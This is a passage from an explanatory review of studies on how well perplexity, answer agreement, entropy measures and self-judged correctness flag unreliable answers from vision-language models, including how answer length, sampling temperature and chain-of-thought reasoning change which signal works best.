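The study gives good evidence that perplexity and agreement can both pick out more reliable answers to simple visual questions, and that a model's own judgement of an answer it has just given is a poor guide to that answer's reliability. It doesn't establish that agreement is better than perplexity in general. The larger differences between the two vary by model, and on Dyn-VQA they depend on the choice of measure.

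Welch and colleagues later compared the same three kinds of confidence as continuous scores. For verbalized confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" instead of its yes-or-no reply. They could then compare verbalized confidence with the other signals without fitting a threshold.

Another limitation is that all three models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ding and colleagues compared perplexity and agreement at only one size of each. They did test larger versions for verbalized confidence. Warning the model that it would be punished for wrongly saying "certain" reduced overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL but had little effect on the smaller versions. Perplexity and agreement might also change with size, so it is unclear whether Qwen2.5-VL's repeated errors would persist in a larger version.

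## Why answer length and temperature change which signal is better

Ding and colleagues found that neither perplexity nor agreement was consistently the better signal. This may be because the better signal depends on the length of the answer. Seifi and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on twelve open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, covering three sizes from each of two generations of the InternVL and Qwen-VL series.

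They grouped the questions by the length of answer required. For short answers, they used ScienceQA and MMMU, where the model replies with an option number, and MM-Vet, whose 218 questions call for a word or phrase. For sentence-length answers, they used 200 questions from FSVQA. For long answers, they used the 60 open-ended questions of LLaVA-Bench and asked the MM-Vet questions again with a request for a detailed answer.

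Each model gave its answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4o marked it as right or wrong. The model then answered again at temperature 1, once to measure token entropy and ten times for the methods that compare samples. The researchers also tested P(true), which involves showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and taking the probability of "true" relative to "false".

The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over the twelve models, and the number of times the vision-language model has to run for that score, including the run that produces the answer.

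| Score | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy at temperature 1 performs almost as well as kernel language entropy on short answers, with less than a fifth of the computation, but it is little better than guessing on long answers. Kernel language entropy performs nearly as well on long answers as on short ones. P(true) performs best on sentence-length answers.

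### How a low temperature hides uncertainty

On short answers, the same entropy score drops from 0.75 to 0.62 when it is computed from the run at temperature 0.1. Seifi and colleagues explain that a low temperature sharpens the distribution so much that nearly every entropy is close to zero.

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The entropy at temperature 1 is 0.61. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the tenth power, from 2.3 to about 4,800, and reduces the entropy to 0.002.

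The ranking is lost in this example because Seifi and colleagues compute entropy after top-p sampling has discarded unlikely tokens. Sharpening alone would keep the answers in the same order, since with two options entropy falls as the top probability rises, whatever the temperature. But their top-p setting of 0.9 removes the second option whenever the first reaches 90%, which makes the entropy exactly zero. At temperature 1, this happens only to answers with an original probability of at least 90%, but at temperature 0.1 it happens to every answer above about 55%, so an answer at 56% gets the same score as one at 99%.

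The coverage results also suggest that many answers have tied scores. On MMMU, with a 20% error budget, token entropy had an average coverage of zero at temperature 0.1 and 15% at temperature 1. If a large group of answers all have zero entropy and more than a fifth of them are wrong, even the strictest threshold exceeds the budget. The sampling filters would have forced many P(true) values to 0.5 or 1, so Seifi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the unmodified probabilities.

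They ran the model a second time because one different token changes all the distributions that follow it. But before the temperature is applied, the distribution for the first token is the same in both runs. For a one-token answer, someone with access to the unmodified scores could therefore calculate the entropy at temperature 1 from the original run, with almost no extra computation. For a longer answer, they could do the same for each token in the original run's text, but this is a different measure from the one in the table, since a second run may produce a different answer.

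Temperature made much less difference to longer answers. It raised the AUROC of token entropy by 0.04 on sentence-length answers and 0.01 on long answers, so something other than temperature limits the score on these answers.

### When all the samples agree

On the two multiple-choice sets, ten samples formed only 1.4 and 2.3 distinct groups of answers on average. The table compares these averages with the one for MM-Vet and gives the AUROC of each score.

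| Benchmark | Groups in ten samples | Token entropy, temperature 1 | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy ranks ScienceQA answers as well as token entropy does, so Seifi and colleagues go too far when they describe it as uninformative on short answers because of these ties. A score can have many ties and still identify a good share of the errors. For example, if 85 of 100 answers are correct and the samples disagree on ten of the correct answers and ten of the wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.77 even though the other 80 answers are tied.

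However, five of the 80 tied answers in this example are wrong, so no threshold can bring the error rate of the accepted answers below 6%. More samples would separate some of the tied answers, but the benefit may be small. In a test of Qwen models on a subset of the questions, increasing the samples from 10 to 20 raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.68.

Token entropy does at least as well as comparing samples on both multiple-choice sets, as expected when answers have only one likely wording. Comparing meanings should help on MM-Vet, where wordings vary, and kernel language entropy's small lead on short answers comes entirely from that set. But semantic entropy does worse than token entropy on MM-Vet, probably because it treats two answers as either the same in meaning or different, with no degrees of similarity.

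Seifi and colleagues tested the effect of format directly by removing the options from ScienceQA and MMMU and asking for the answer. Average accuracy fell from 65% to 36%. The AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.76 to 0.79, and that of kernel language entropy, which compares sampled answers, rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Comparing samples therefore has the advantage on open questions, but the two signals remain close when the answers stay short.

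### Longer answers to the same questions

MM-Vet gives the clearest evidence about length because the researchers used the same images and questions twice and changed only the instruction. Accuracy was almost the same, at 55.4% for brief answers and 54.6% for detailed ones, but the ranking of the scores changed:

| Score | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
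| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Word choice and filler words affect token entropy more in detailed answers than in short ones. Comparing the meanings of whole answers largely avoids this problem. P(true) improves with detailed answers, perhaps because they give the model more to assess than a single word does.

There are two reasons to be careful with the long-answer results. First, answers had a limit of 170 tokens, which the Qwen3-VL models reached on almost every long question, so many of their answers were cut off. But token entropy also fell for other models, such as InternVL3.5-8B, where it went from 0.74 to 0.58. Second, each answer is marked only right or wrong, so one false claim can make a mostly correct long answer count as wrong, and a single score can't show where the mistake is.

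### Sentences and self-judgement

P(true) had the best AUROC on sentences, 0.72 compared with 0.68 for kernel language entropy. It also allowed more coverage at a 20% error budget, 65% compared with 56%. Seifi and colleagues suggest this is because each sentence answers a question about one fact, so a single true-or-false judgement can cover it. This is plausible, but the result for sentences depends on one set of 200 questions. They repeated the test with different random seeds, but that doesn't show how much the result would change with different questions.

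P(true) also improves with model size. Its average AUROC across all the benchmarks was 0.66 for the 2B models, 0.71 for the 7B and 8B models, and 0.75 for models with 26 billion or more parameters. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers, P(true) scored higher than kernel language entropy in the largest group, at 0.76 against 0.72. In this study, comparing samples was therefore better on long answers only for the small and medium models.

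P(true) uses the probability a model gives to the word "true". That probability can be lower for wrong answers even if the model outputs "true" every time. P(true) can therefore be useful for ranking answers, even though Ding and colleagues found that models nearly always label their own answers certain.

A suitable threshold is still hard to find. When Seifi and colleagues used one P(true) threshold for all the benchmarks, its match rate on ScienceQA was 0.64, whereas trusting every answer would have given 0.85.

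### Choosing the score by answer length

Since no score was best at every length, Seifi and colleagues built a router that chooses a score based on the length of the generated answer. It uses maximum token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. Answers of 6 to 60 words and those of more than 60 words have separate thresholds. The router uses questions with known answers to convert each score into an estimated probability of error, so that scores from different length groups can be compared.

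They also tested an optional extra step, in which the model answers again with permission to say "unknown". If it does, the router marks the original answer as unconfident, whatever its score. These are the averages over all the benchmarks:

| Method | Cost | AUROC | Coverage at 20% error | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 11× | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.702 |
| Router | 2× | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.721 |
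| Router with "unknown" step | 3× | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.746 |

The basic router matched the best single method's AUROC with much less computation. Using kernel language entropy instead of P(true) for the long answers barely changed the ranking but raised the average computation to about five times that of generating one answer.

The "unknown" step ranks answers poorly by itself, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it catches some errors that the other scores miss. Adding it raises the router's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81 on short answers and from 0.72 to 0.79 on sentences. Coverage on short answers stays at 49%, however, which suggests that the step mostly catches errors in the middle of the ranking and misses many of the most confident ones.

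The researchers chose the router's rules after comparing the scores on these benchmarks, and they fitted its thresholds on questions from the same sets. Several versions of the router gave similar results, so its success probably doesn't depend on one lucky choice. Still, a new benchmark would be a better test, especially one with a different mix of answer lengths.

### How many questions a system could answer

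Even the best scores leave a large gap between actual and possible coverage. With a 20% error budget, Seifi and colleagues compare the best single method with a perfect ranking of the same answers:

| Answer length | Best single method | Coverage | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Kernel language entropy | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Sentence | P(true) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Long | P(true) | 0.36 | 0.70 |

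The router with the "unknown" step reaches 0.49, 0.68 and 0.36, so it barely narrows the gap. A system that accepts long answers under these conditions would answer about a third of the questions and still be wrong on up to a fifth of them.

Coverage on short answers also varied widely between benchmarks. Token entropy at temperature 1 allowed 95% coverage on ScienceQA, 38% on MM-Vet and 15% on MMMU. The models averaged 85% accuracy on ScienceQA, so many could answer every question and stay within the budget. They averaged 46% on MMMU, where a perfect ranking would allow about 57% coverage, nearly four times what token entropy achieved.

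Coverage depends at least as much on the model as on the confidence score. It ranged from 20% for the weakest model to 61% for the strongest, averaged over three of the main scores. AUROC varied much less between models, from 0.67 to 0.75. Someone who wants a system to answer more questions may therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from a better confidence score.

### Why other studies rank the signals differently

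Other comparisons are less favourable to token probabilities on short answers. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on A-OKVQA. Scores based on token probability or token entropy had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64, while semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78.

The researchers used greedy decoding for the answer and drew ten samples at temperature 1, much like Seifi and colleagues. But they don't report the temperature at which they computed token entropy, the prompt, or whether the models saw answer options. We would need these details to explain the difference, so the explanations below are conjectures.

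A low temperature would fit the A-OKVQA numbers well. Over the five models, the mean AUROC was 0.60 for average token entropy and 0.72 for semantic entropy. These are close to the 0.61 and 0.73 in Seifi and colleagues' short-answer tests, which measured average token entropy at temperature 0.1. However, greedy decoding doesn't require lowering the temperature, since the most probable token is the same at any temperature.

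The same study's results on OK-VQA also suggest that temperature is only part of the explanation. For Gemma3-4B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean AUROC of average token entropy was 0.58 on A-OKVQA but 0.67 on OK-VQA. For LLaVA-NeXT alone, token entropy reached 0.729 on OK-VQA, better than semantic entropy's 0.685. If Huy and colleagues used the same settings for both datasets, something besides temperature must have made token entropy worse on A-OKVQA.

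Answer length could be part of the reason. On A-OKVQA, the average and maximum token probability had AUROCs of 0.634 and 0.522 for LLaVA-NeXT. These would be identical if every answer were scored on a single token, so many of the scored answers must have had at least two tokens, but the second could be the token that ends the answer. The paper's examples include one-word answers such as "pouch" and "bag", so they don't suggest that the answers were long.

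Multiple-choice format is a less likely explanation, because in Seifi and colleagues' tests, answer options made comparing samples less useful relative to token entropy, the opposite of what Huy and colleagues found. A-OKVQA itself isn't always difficult for token probabilities either. Length-normalized confidence did better on it in Mushtaq and colleagues' tests, although those used older models.

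Seifi and colleagues used MM-Vet, as did Huy and colleagues, so their results can be compared more closely. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.72 in both studies. The AUROC of token entropy varied much more. Seifi and colleagues found 0.74 for brief answers and 0.57 for detailed ones. Huy and colleagues found values in between, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.61 for Gemma3. Answers of intermediate length could explain this, but so could differences between the models or in how the researchers computed entropy.

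Hoche and colleagues found smaller differences between token entropy and semantic entropy. They specify greedy decoding for a preliminary experiment on how models use images, but the main comparison may have used different settings. They also calculated kernel language entropy with a different kernel from the one Seifi and colleagues used, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

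The temperature used to draw samples matters too. Huy and colleagues found that their method, which adds noise to the image before each sample, worked best at temperatures between 0.8 and 1. Lower temperatures reduced the variety of answers. A fair comparison therefore has to report the temperature used to compute token probabilities, the temperature used to draw samples, and any filters that discard tokens.

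Answer length is the best-supported explanation, because the MM-Vet experiment changed the instruction while keeping the models and questions the same. Measuring entropy at a low temperature also had a clear effect in Seifi and colleagues' study. Neither answer length nor temperature fully explains the poor results on A-OKVQA.

All three studies used open-weight models, so they don't show whether the same pattern holds for closed models released in 2026. Seifi and colleagues' router needs token probabilities, so it can't run on a model such as GPT-6 Astra. Users could still compare samples with kernel language entropy. On the open models, this would have lowered ranking quality only slightly on multiple-choice questions, by 0.01 on ScienceQA and 0.04 on MMMU, but it would have required many more runs.

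## What happens when the model reasons before answering

In most of the comparisons so far, the model answered directly. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the question step by step. Welch and colleagues found that this largely reverses the ranking of the confidence signals.

The researchers tested four models that reason only when told to: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question under two prompts, one with an instruction to give only the answer and one with an instruction to think step by step and describe the relevant cues before answering. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason before every answer.

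The questions came from four datasets. Oxford-IIIT Pet questions are about the breed of a cat or dog, OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and MathVista has mathematical questions about figures and charts. In MMMU-Pro-Vision, the expert-written MMMU Pro questions appear inside the image. Token-probability scores covered only the final answer, not the reasoning. Agreement was the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer.

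### The two signals change places

The table shows how well each signal ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, measured by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Sequence probability, direct | With chain-of-thought | Thinking model | Agreement, direct | With chain-of-thought | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
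| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On MathVista, sequence probability was a better signal than answer agreement when the model answered directly. With chain-of-thought, the PRR of sequence probability halved and that of agreement doubled. In the Thinking model, sequence probability was practically useless.

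The other three models followed the same pattern. Sequence probability ranked direct answers better than agreement did in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. With chain-of-thought, agreement did better in 15 of the 16, although its lead for InternVL3 on OK-VQA was only 0.545 to 0.539. Reasoning lowered the PRR of sequence probability in all 16 combinations and raised the PRR of agreement in 12. The four exceptions were all on the pet breeds dataset.

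Better accuracy can hide this loss. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B got 63.6% of single answers right when it answered directly, and the Thinking model got 80.3% right. Welch and colleagues report AUGRC, the share of all questions that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage. For sequence probability, AUGRC improved from 0.143 to 0.104 because the Thinking model made fewer mistakes. But rejecting the Thinking model's answers at random would give about 0.099, half its error rate, so the confidence score contributed nothing to the improvement.

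Calibration changed in the same direction. Without reasoning, sequence probability had a lower calibration error than agreement and self-reported confidence in 13 of the 16 settings. With reasoning, agreement had the lowest error in 13 of the 16. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in every setting, but it was still poor on difficult questions. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the error for agreement with chain-of-thought was between 0.28 and 0.54, far too high to treat the score as the probability that an answer is right.

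### One line of reasoning against many

Welch and colleagues attribute the change to what they call implicit answer conditioning. A model predicts its final answer from everything before it, including its own reasoning. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final tokens are easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right.

For example, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, checked which option Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured at each stage of answering a geometry question. Two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the model has to find angle 2, which is opposite angle 1 and so is also 50°. Before any reasoning, the model favoured 50°. After an opening step that only restated the problem, it favoured 130°, and its next steps justified this by treating the angles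 as neighbours that add up to 180°. By the end, the model had written "130°" as its result, so a high probability for that answer mainly showed that the model was consistent with its own text.

Early conclusions of this kind are common. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues followed 18 models through their reasoning and found that later steps more often reinforced the first answer than revised it. When the final answer was wrong, its probability stayed high or rose. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking settled on its correct answers after a median of six steps, which was longer than the ordinary version took, but it settled on its wrong answers after a median of only one step.

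In symbols, let $x$ be the image and question, $r$ one chain of reasoning (a trace), and $a$ the answer. The final tokens give

$$P(a \mid x, r)$$

which is the probability of the answer given that particular trace. Agreement depends on many traces. The following account is a derivation from the definitions of the two signals, and Welch and colleagues' experiments don't test it directly. If the model draws a new trace and then an answer each time, the overall chance of answer $a$ is

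$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The expected share of samples that give a fixed answer $a$ equals this average. The share that give the majority answer is slightly higher.

Suppose 60% of traces conclude that angle 2 is 130° and 40% conclude that it is 50°. Suppose also that after each trace, the model gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. A single run will then nearly always show a confidence of 0.99, whichever answer it reaches, but over many runs 130° will come up about 60% of the time. The final token probabilities miss the uncertainty over which trace the model writes, because they are computed after the trace is written.

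When the model answers directly with one token, agreement between sampled answers is only a noisy estimate of a probability the model has already computed. When it reasons first, the probability it computes for an answer depends on the one trace it has written, while agreement estimates the average of that probability over all traces. Repeated sampling therefore adds information that a single run doesn't contain.

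Monte Carlo sequence entropy doesn't measure this average, because it scores each sampled answer only after its own trace. In the example, its expected value is about 0.06, while the entropy of the averaged distribution is 0.67. Someone with access to token probabilities could instead take one fixed answer, compute its probability after each of the ten traces, and average the results. This gives the same expected value as counting matches, with less noise. The benefit is small when nearly every trace ends in a firm conclusion.

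*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) closely parallels this analysis for text models. It writes the answer distribution as the same average over traces, and defines a "Tunnel Index" as the entropy of that distribution minus the average entropy after one trace. In the angle example, the index is 0.62. When the traces and answers come from the model's own distribution, the index can't be negative, because learning which trace the model wrote can't increase average uncertainty about its answer. Welch and colleagues' results suggest that the confidence added by a trace goes to right and wrong answers about equally. If it went mainly to correct answers, it wouldn't harm the ranking.

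The average over traces in the derivation is a different distribution from the one the model would use to answer directly, because reasoning can change which answer is more likely. Welch and colleagues also sampled with each model's recommended settings, which modify the distribution, so their agreement scores estimate an average under those settings. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the settings include a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, which may affect an answer named in the reasoning.

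Reasoning may also make agreement a better signal by making the samples more varied. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered MMMU-Pro-Vision directly, its majority answers were 38.5% correct and the calibration error of agreement was 0.53. If agreement was too high in every bin, average agreement was about 0.91. The samples were then nearly unanimous on most questions, whether the majority answer was right or wrong, which fits the PRR of only 0.107. With chain-of-thought, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.82, so agreement can differ more between right and wrong answers.

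### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is right, reasoning should raise token-based confidence in wrong answers too. Welch and colleagues grouped the MathVista questions by whether the answer was right before and after reasoning. Token-based scores tended to rise in every group, including the one where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. Agreement and self-reported confidence showed no such general rise.

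They also measured how the probability of the final answer changed as Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned. They cut each reasoning trace off at successive points and computed the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

Longer reasoning traces went with lower confidence scores, even after the researchers controlled for correctness, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the rise in confidence. Harder questions probably lead to both longer traces and lower confidence.

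The number of times the answer appears in the reasoning trace is more informative. On OK-VQA, Qwen3-VL-32B gave its answer a higher probability when that answer appeared more often in its reasoning, and this held even among wrong answers alone. The correlation appeared across all the datasets and models with chain-of-thought prompts, whereas agreement and self-reported confidence were almost unrelated to the number of mentions. The mentions may not cause the higher probability, because a model that was confident from the start might both name its answer more often and give it a higher probability.

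The masking experiment addresses this objection by changing the trace. Where Qwen3-VL-8B had named its final answer in its reasoning, Welch and colleagues replaced every exact mention of that answer with a mask marker. They then recomputed the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy couldn't change. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The table shows the PRR in each condition.

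| Dataset and score | Direct answer | Full reasoning | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| MathVista, sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, perplexity | 0.513 | 0.100 | 0.184 | −0.050 |

On OK-VQA, removing the answer from the reasoning restored most of the lost ranking quality, while removing random tokens restored little. This is strong evidence that much of the loss occurs because the reasoning contains the answer. It doesn't show that the masked reasoning is a good source of confidence. Without the answer, the model may rely on the image and question instead, which would explain why the result is so close to that for direct answers.

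The effect was much weaker on MathVista, where masking the answer recovered only a fifth of the loss in sequence probability. A calculation can determine its result without stating it, so "180 − 50 =" makes 130 predictable even if every "130" is masked. Random masking made the ranking worse than chance, which suggests that the gaps also damaged the argument. The experiment therefore separates the two effects less clearly on MathVista than on OK-VQA.

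In a more extreme test of this mechanism, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation on 200 MathVista questions, with all its earlier answers still in view. After a single round, the log probability of the answer was close to zero, meaning the model was almost certain, but its accuracy had not improved.

The problem also turned up in work on text models. The plan for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) included a comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. The paper reports that the probabilities for the final choice were heavily biased when the reasoning had already named an option.

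### Does every reasoning model lose the signal?

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) found a similar drop in a separate test, but not in every model. The test used 1,000 of the harder questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph, and measured how well the entropy of the answer separated wrong "yes" answers from correct ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.492, no better than guessing, for the Thinking version.

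Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, reached 0.716 on the same questions. Singal concludes that the loss depends on how developers train the model. That is plausible, but the test included no version of GLM without reasoning, so GLM may also have lost some of its signal. The comparison between the two Qwen models is also limited because the Thinking version gave no clear yes or no on 22% of the questions, and its entropy might have been high on those. Its result also depends on just 34 wrong "yes" answers.

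Singal used greedy decoding and asks whether random sampling would restore the signal. Welch and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't. They ran the same Thinking model at a temperature of 1, and sequence probability still had a PRR of 0.12 or less on three of their four datasets.

The exception was MMMU-Pro-Vision, where it kept a PRR of 0.357. Singal found something comparable on HallusionBench, a set of questions about visual illusions, edited images and charts, where the Thinking model's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662. On hard questions, the reasoning may end without a firm conclusion, leaving some of the uncertainty in the final token probabilities.

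The reasoning trace gives another signal from a single run. Singal averaged the entropy over the trace's tokens instead of the answer's. On POPE, this raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.647 for Qwen and from 0.716 to 0.759 for GLM. In a pilot with Qwen on 97 free-form questions from VQA v2, trace entropy scored 0.733 and answer entropy scored 0.467. These results fit the averaging account, since the uncertainty is in the choice of trace, but the samples are small.

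Trace length also predicted errors. On POPE, Qwen's traces averaged 74 tokens before a wrong "yes" and 60 before a correct one, and length had an AUROC of 0.710. But a length cut-off doesn't carry over well to other questions. When Singal applied a length cut-off from POPE to HallusionBench, it accepted only 23% of the questions, compared with 46% for a cut-off on the entropy of the trace, and the answers it accepted were slightly less accurate.

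### Where agreement is not the best signal

Agreement usually outperforms sequence probability when the model reasons before answering, but other scores sometimes outperform agreement. Welch and colleagues compared seven scores in 20 settings with reasoning, including the Thinking model. Agreement had the highest PRR in ten of them, self-reported confidence in seven, and a form of Monte Carlo sequence entropy in three.

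The clearest exception is Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA, where agreement had the lowest PRR of all seven scores (0.346), compared with 0.394 for sequence probability and 0.463 for Monte Carlo sequence entropy. This model's sampling settings may have hidden some disagreement between its answers. Monte Carlo sequence entropy also had a higher PRR than agreement for the Thinking model on MMMU-Pro-Vision (0.556 versus 0.455). This is the dataset where the model's token probabilities had remained somewhat informative, so averaging them over ten traces could still help.

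Both exceptions depend on the measure. Welch and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and correctness, and by that measure agreement was the best score in both cases and in 16 of the 20 settings overall. Spearman's correlation tends to favour coarse scores such as agreement when the outcome is only right or wrong, so these results don't outweigh the PRR results. But they make agreement's losses in these two settings less certain than they appear from PRR alone.

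Self-reported confidence outperformed agreement by both measures in four settings, all on pet breeds. For the Thinking model on pet breeds, self-reported confidence had a PRR of 0.538, compared with 0.223 for agreement. Naming a breed depends mostly on recognition, so new reasoning traces may describe the same features and reach the same wrong breed. To report its confidence, the model processes the image again along with its answer and reasons about its confidence in that answer. This takes one extra run instead of nine but is less dependable. For Gemma3 on MathVista, self-reported confidence had a PRR of only 0.083.

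### How many samples, and at what cost

More samples improve agreement because they give a better estimate of the average over traces. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the variance from sampling shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of samples. When Welch and colleagues varied the number of samples for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, agreement improved steadily with more samples, while the Monte Carlo scores moved up and down. The averaging account would predict this, since extra traces don't remove the inflated confidence from each one.

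Text models give a clearer idea of the size of the gain. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks without images. These are the average AUROCs:

| Subject | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
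|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Agreement starts low because two samples can only match or differ, which leaves most answers tied. It improves by about 0.08 or 0.09 with eight samples but stays behind stated confidence. An equal mix of agreement and stated confidence from two samples outperforms either one alone from eight. Del and colleagues tested no vision-language models, so this two-sample combination is worth trying on images but is unproven there.

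For the text model gpt-oss-20b, Del and colleagues found that agreement was a weaker signal with long reasoning than with short reasoning. They compared the two at the same total number of tokens, which allows many more samples when the traces are short. Welch and colleagues instead held the number of samples at ten, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Reasoning before answering greatly increases the number of tokens a model generates. Direct MathVista answers from Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.5 tokens. With chain-of-thought, the reasoning averaged 168 tokens, so ten samples require about 1,700. The Thinking model averaged 1,373 tokens of reasoning, or nearly 14,000 for ten samples.

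On MathVista, that extra computation improves accuracy and makes the ranking much better. On OK-VQA, chain-of-thought made all four ordinary models less accurate. For three of them, the sequence probability of a direct answer, which takes the least computation, also had a higher PRR than agreement among ten reasoned answers.

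## When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Agreement and token probability both fail when the model repeats the same wrong answer. If a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 0.95, all ten samples will give that answer about 60% of the time, and the model will look confident by both measures. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the 0.95 but doesn't reveal that the answer is wrong.

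A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats in most or all of its samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies these errors in text models, and counts an error as consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. The low temperature makes this standard easier to meet. If a model is choosing between two one-token answers, a wrong answer with a probability of only 0.82 at temperature 1 would meet it about half the time.

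Tan and colleagues tested how well each signal separates correct answers from consistent errors, and from an equal number of errors that vary between samples. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two sets of factual questions:

| Signal | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(true) | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from how the test defines a consistent error. The samples for such an error all agree, while those for a correct answer sometimes don't, so semantic entropy can hardly do better than chance at separating the two. P(true), in which the model judges its own answer, performed best.

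Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors on science questions where the model's answer varied fell sharply with size, but errors where it repeated the same wrong answer stayed level or rose slightly. Checking for agreement would therefore miss a larger share of a large model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues excluded vision-language models, so it is unclear whether this also applies to questions about images.

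Reasoning can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This may help explain why reasoning made agreement a worse signal on pet breeds in Welch and colleagues' tests, even though agreement became a better signal on most other questions.

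### Language habits and stable misreadings

Some consistent errors come from language habits that override the image, as when a model says the color of a blue orange is orange. VILP, a set of 900 examples, tests for this with pictures that contradict the answer suggested by the question's wording. Huy and colleagues found that semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-VL had an AUROC of 0.535 on VILP, close to guessing, compared with 0.702 on A-OKVQA.

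The model may also misread the image the same way every time. In one of Huy and colleagues' examples, a model shown a bag answers "pouch" in every sample. The model encodes the image the same way for each sample, so choosing words at random doesn't lead it to reinterpret the image.

Huy and colleagues tested this explanation on VILP questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. They converted the model's internal vectors for the image into distributions over words and used the average entropy of those distributions to measure how definite the model's reading of the image was. Where the reading was most definite, the sampled answers had low semantic entropy even though they were wrong. Adding slight noise to the image raised that semantic entropy by 0.16 on average.

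This test used only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether noise makes correct answers vary just as much. That matters for any method that changes something between samples.

### What changing the input can reveal

If $x_m$ is the $m$-th changed version of the image and question, the expected agreement with the reference answer $r$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(C_r \mid x_m)$$

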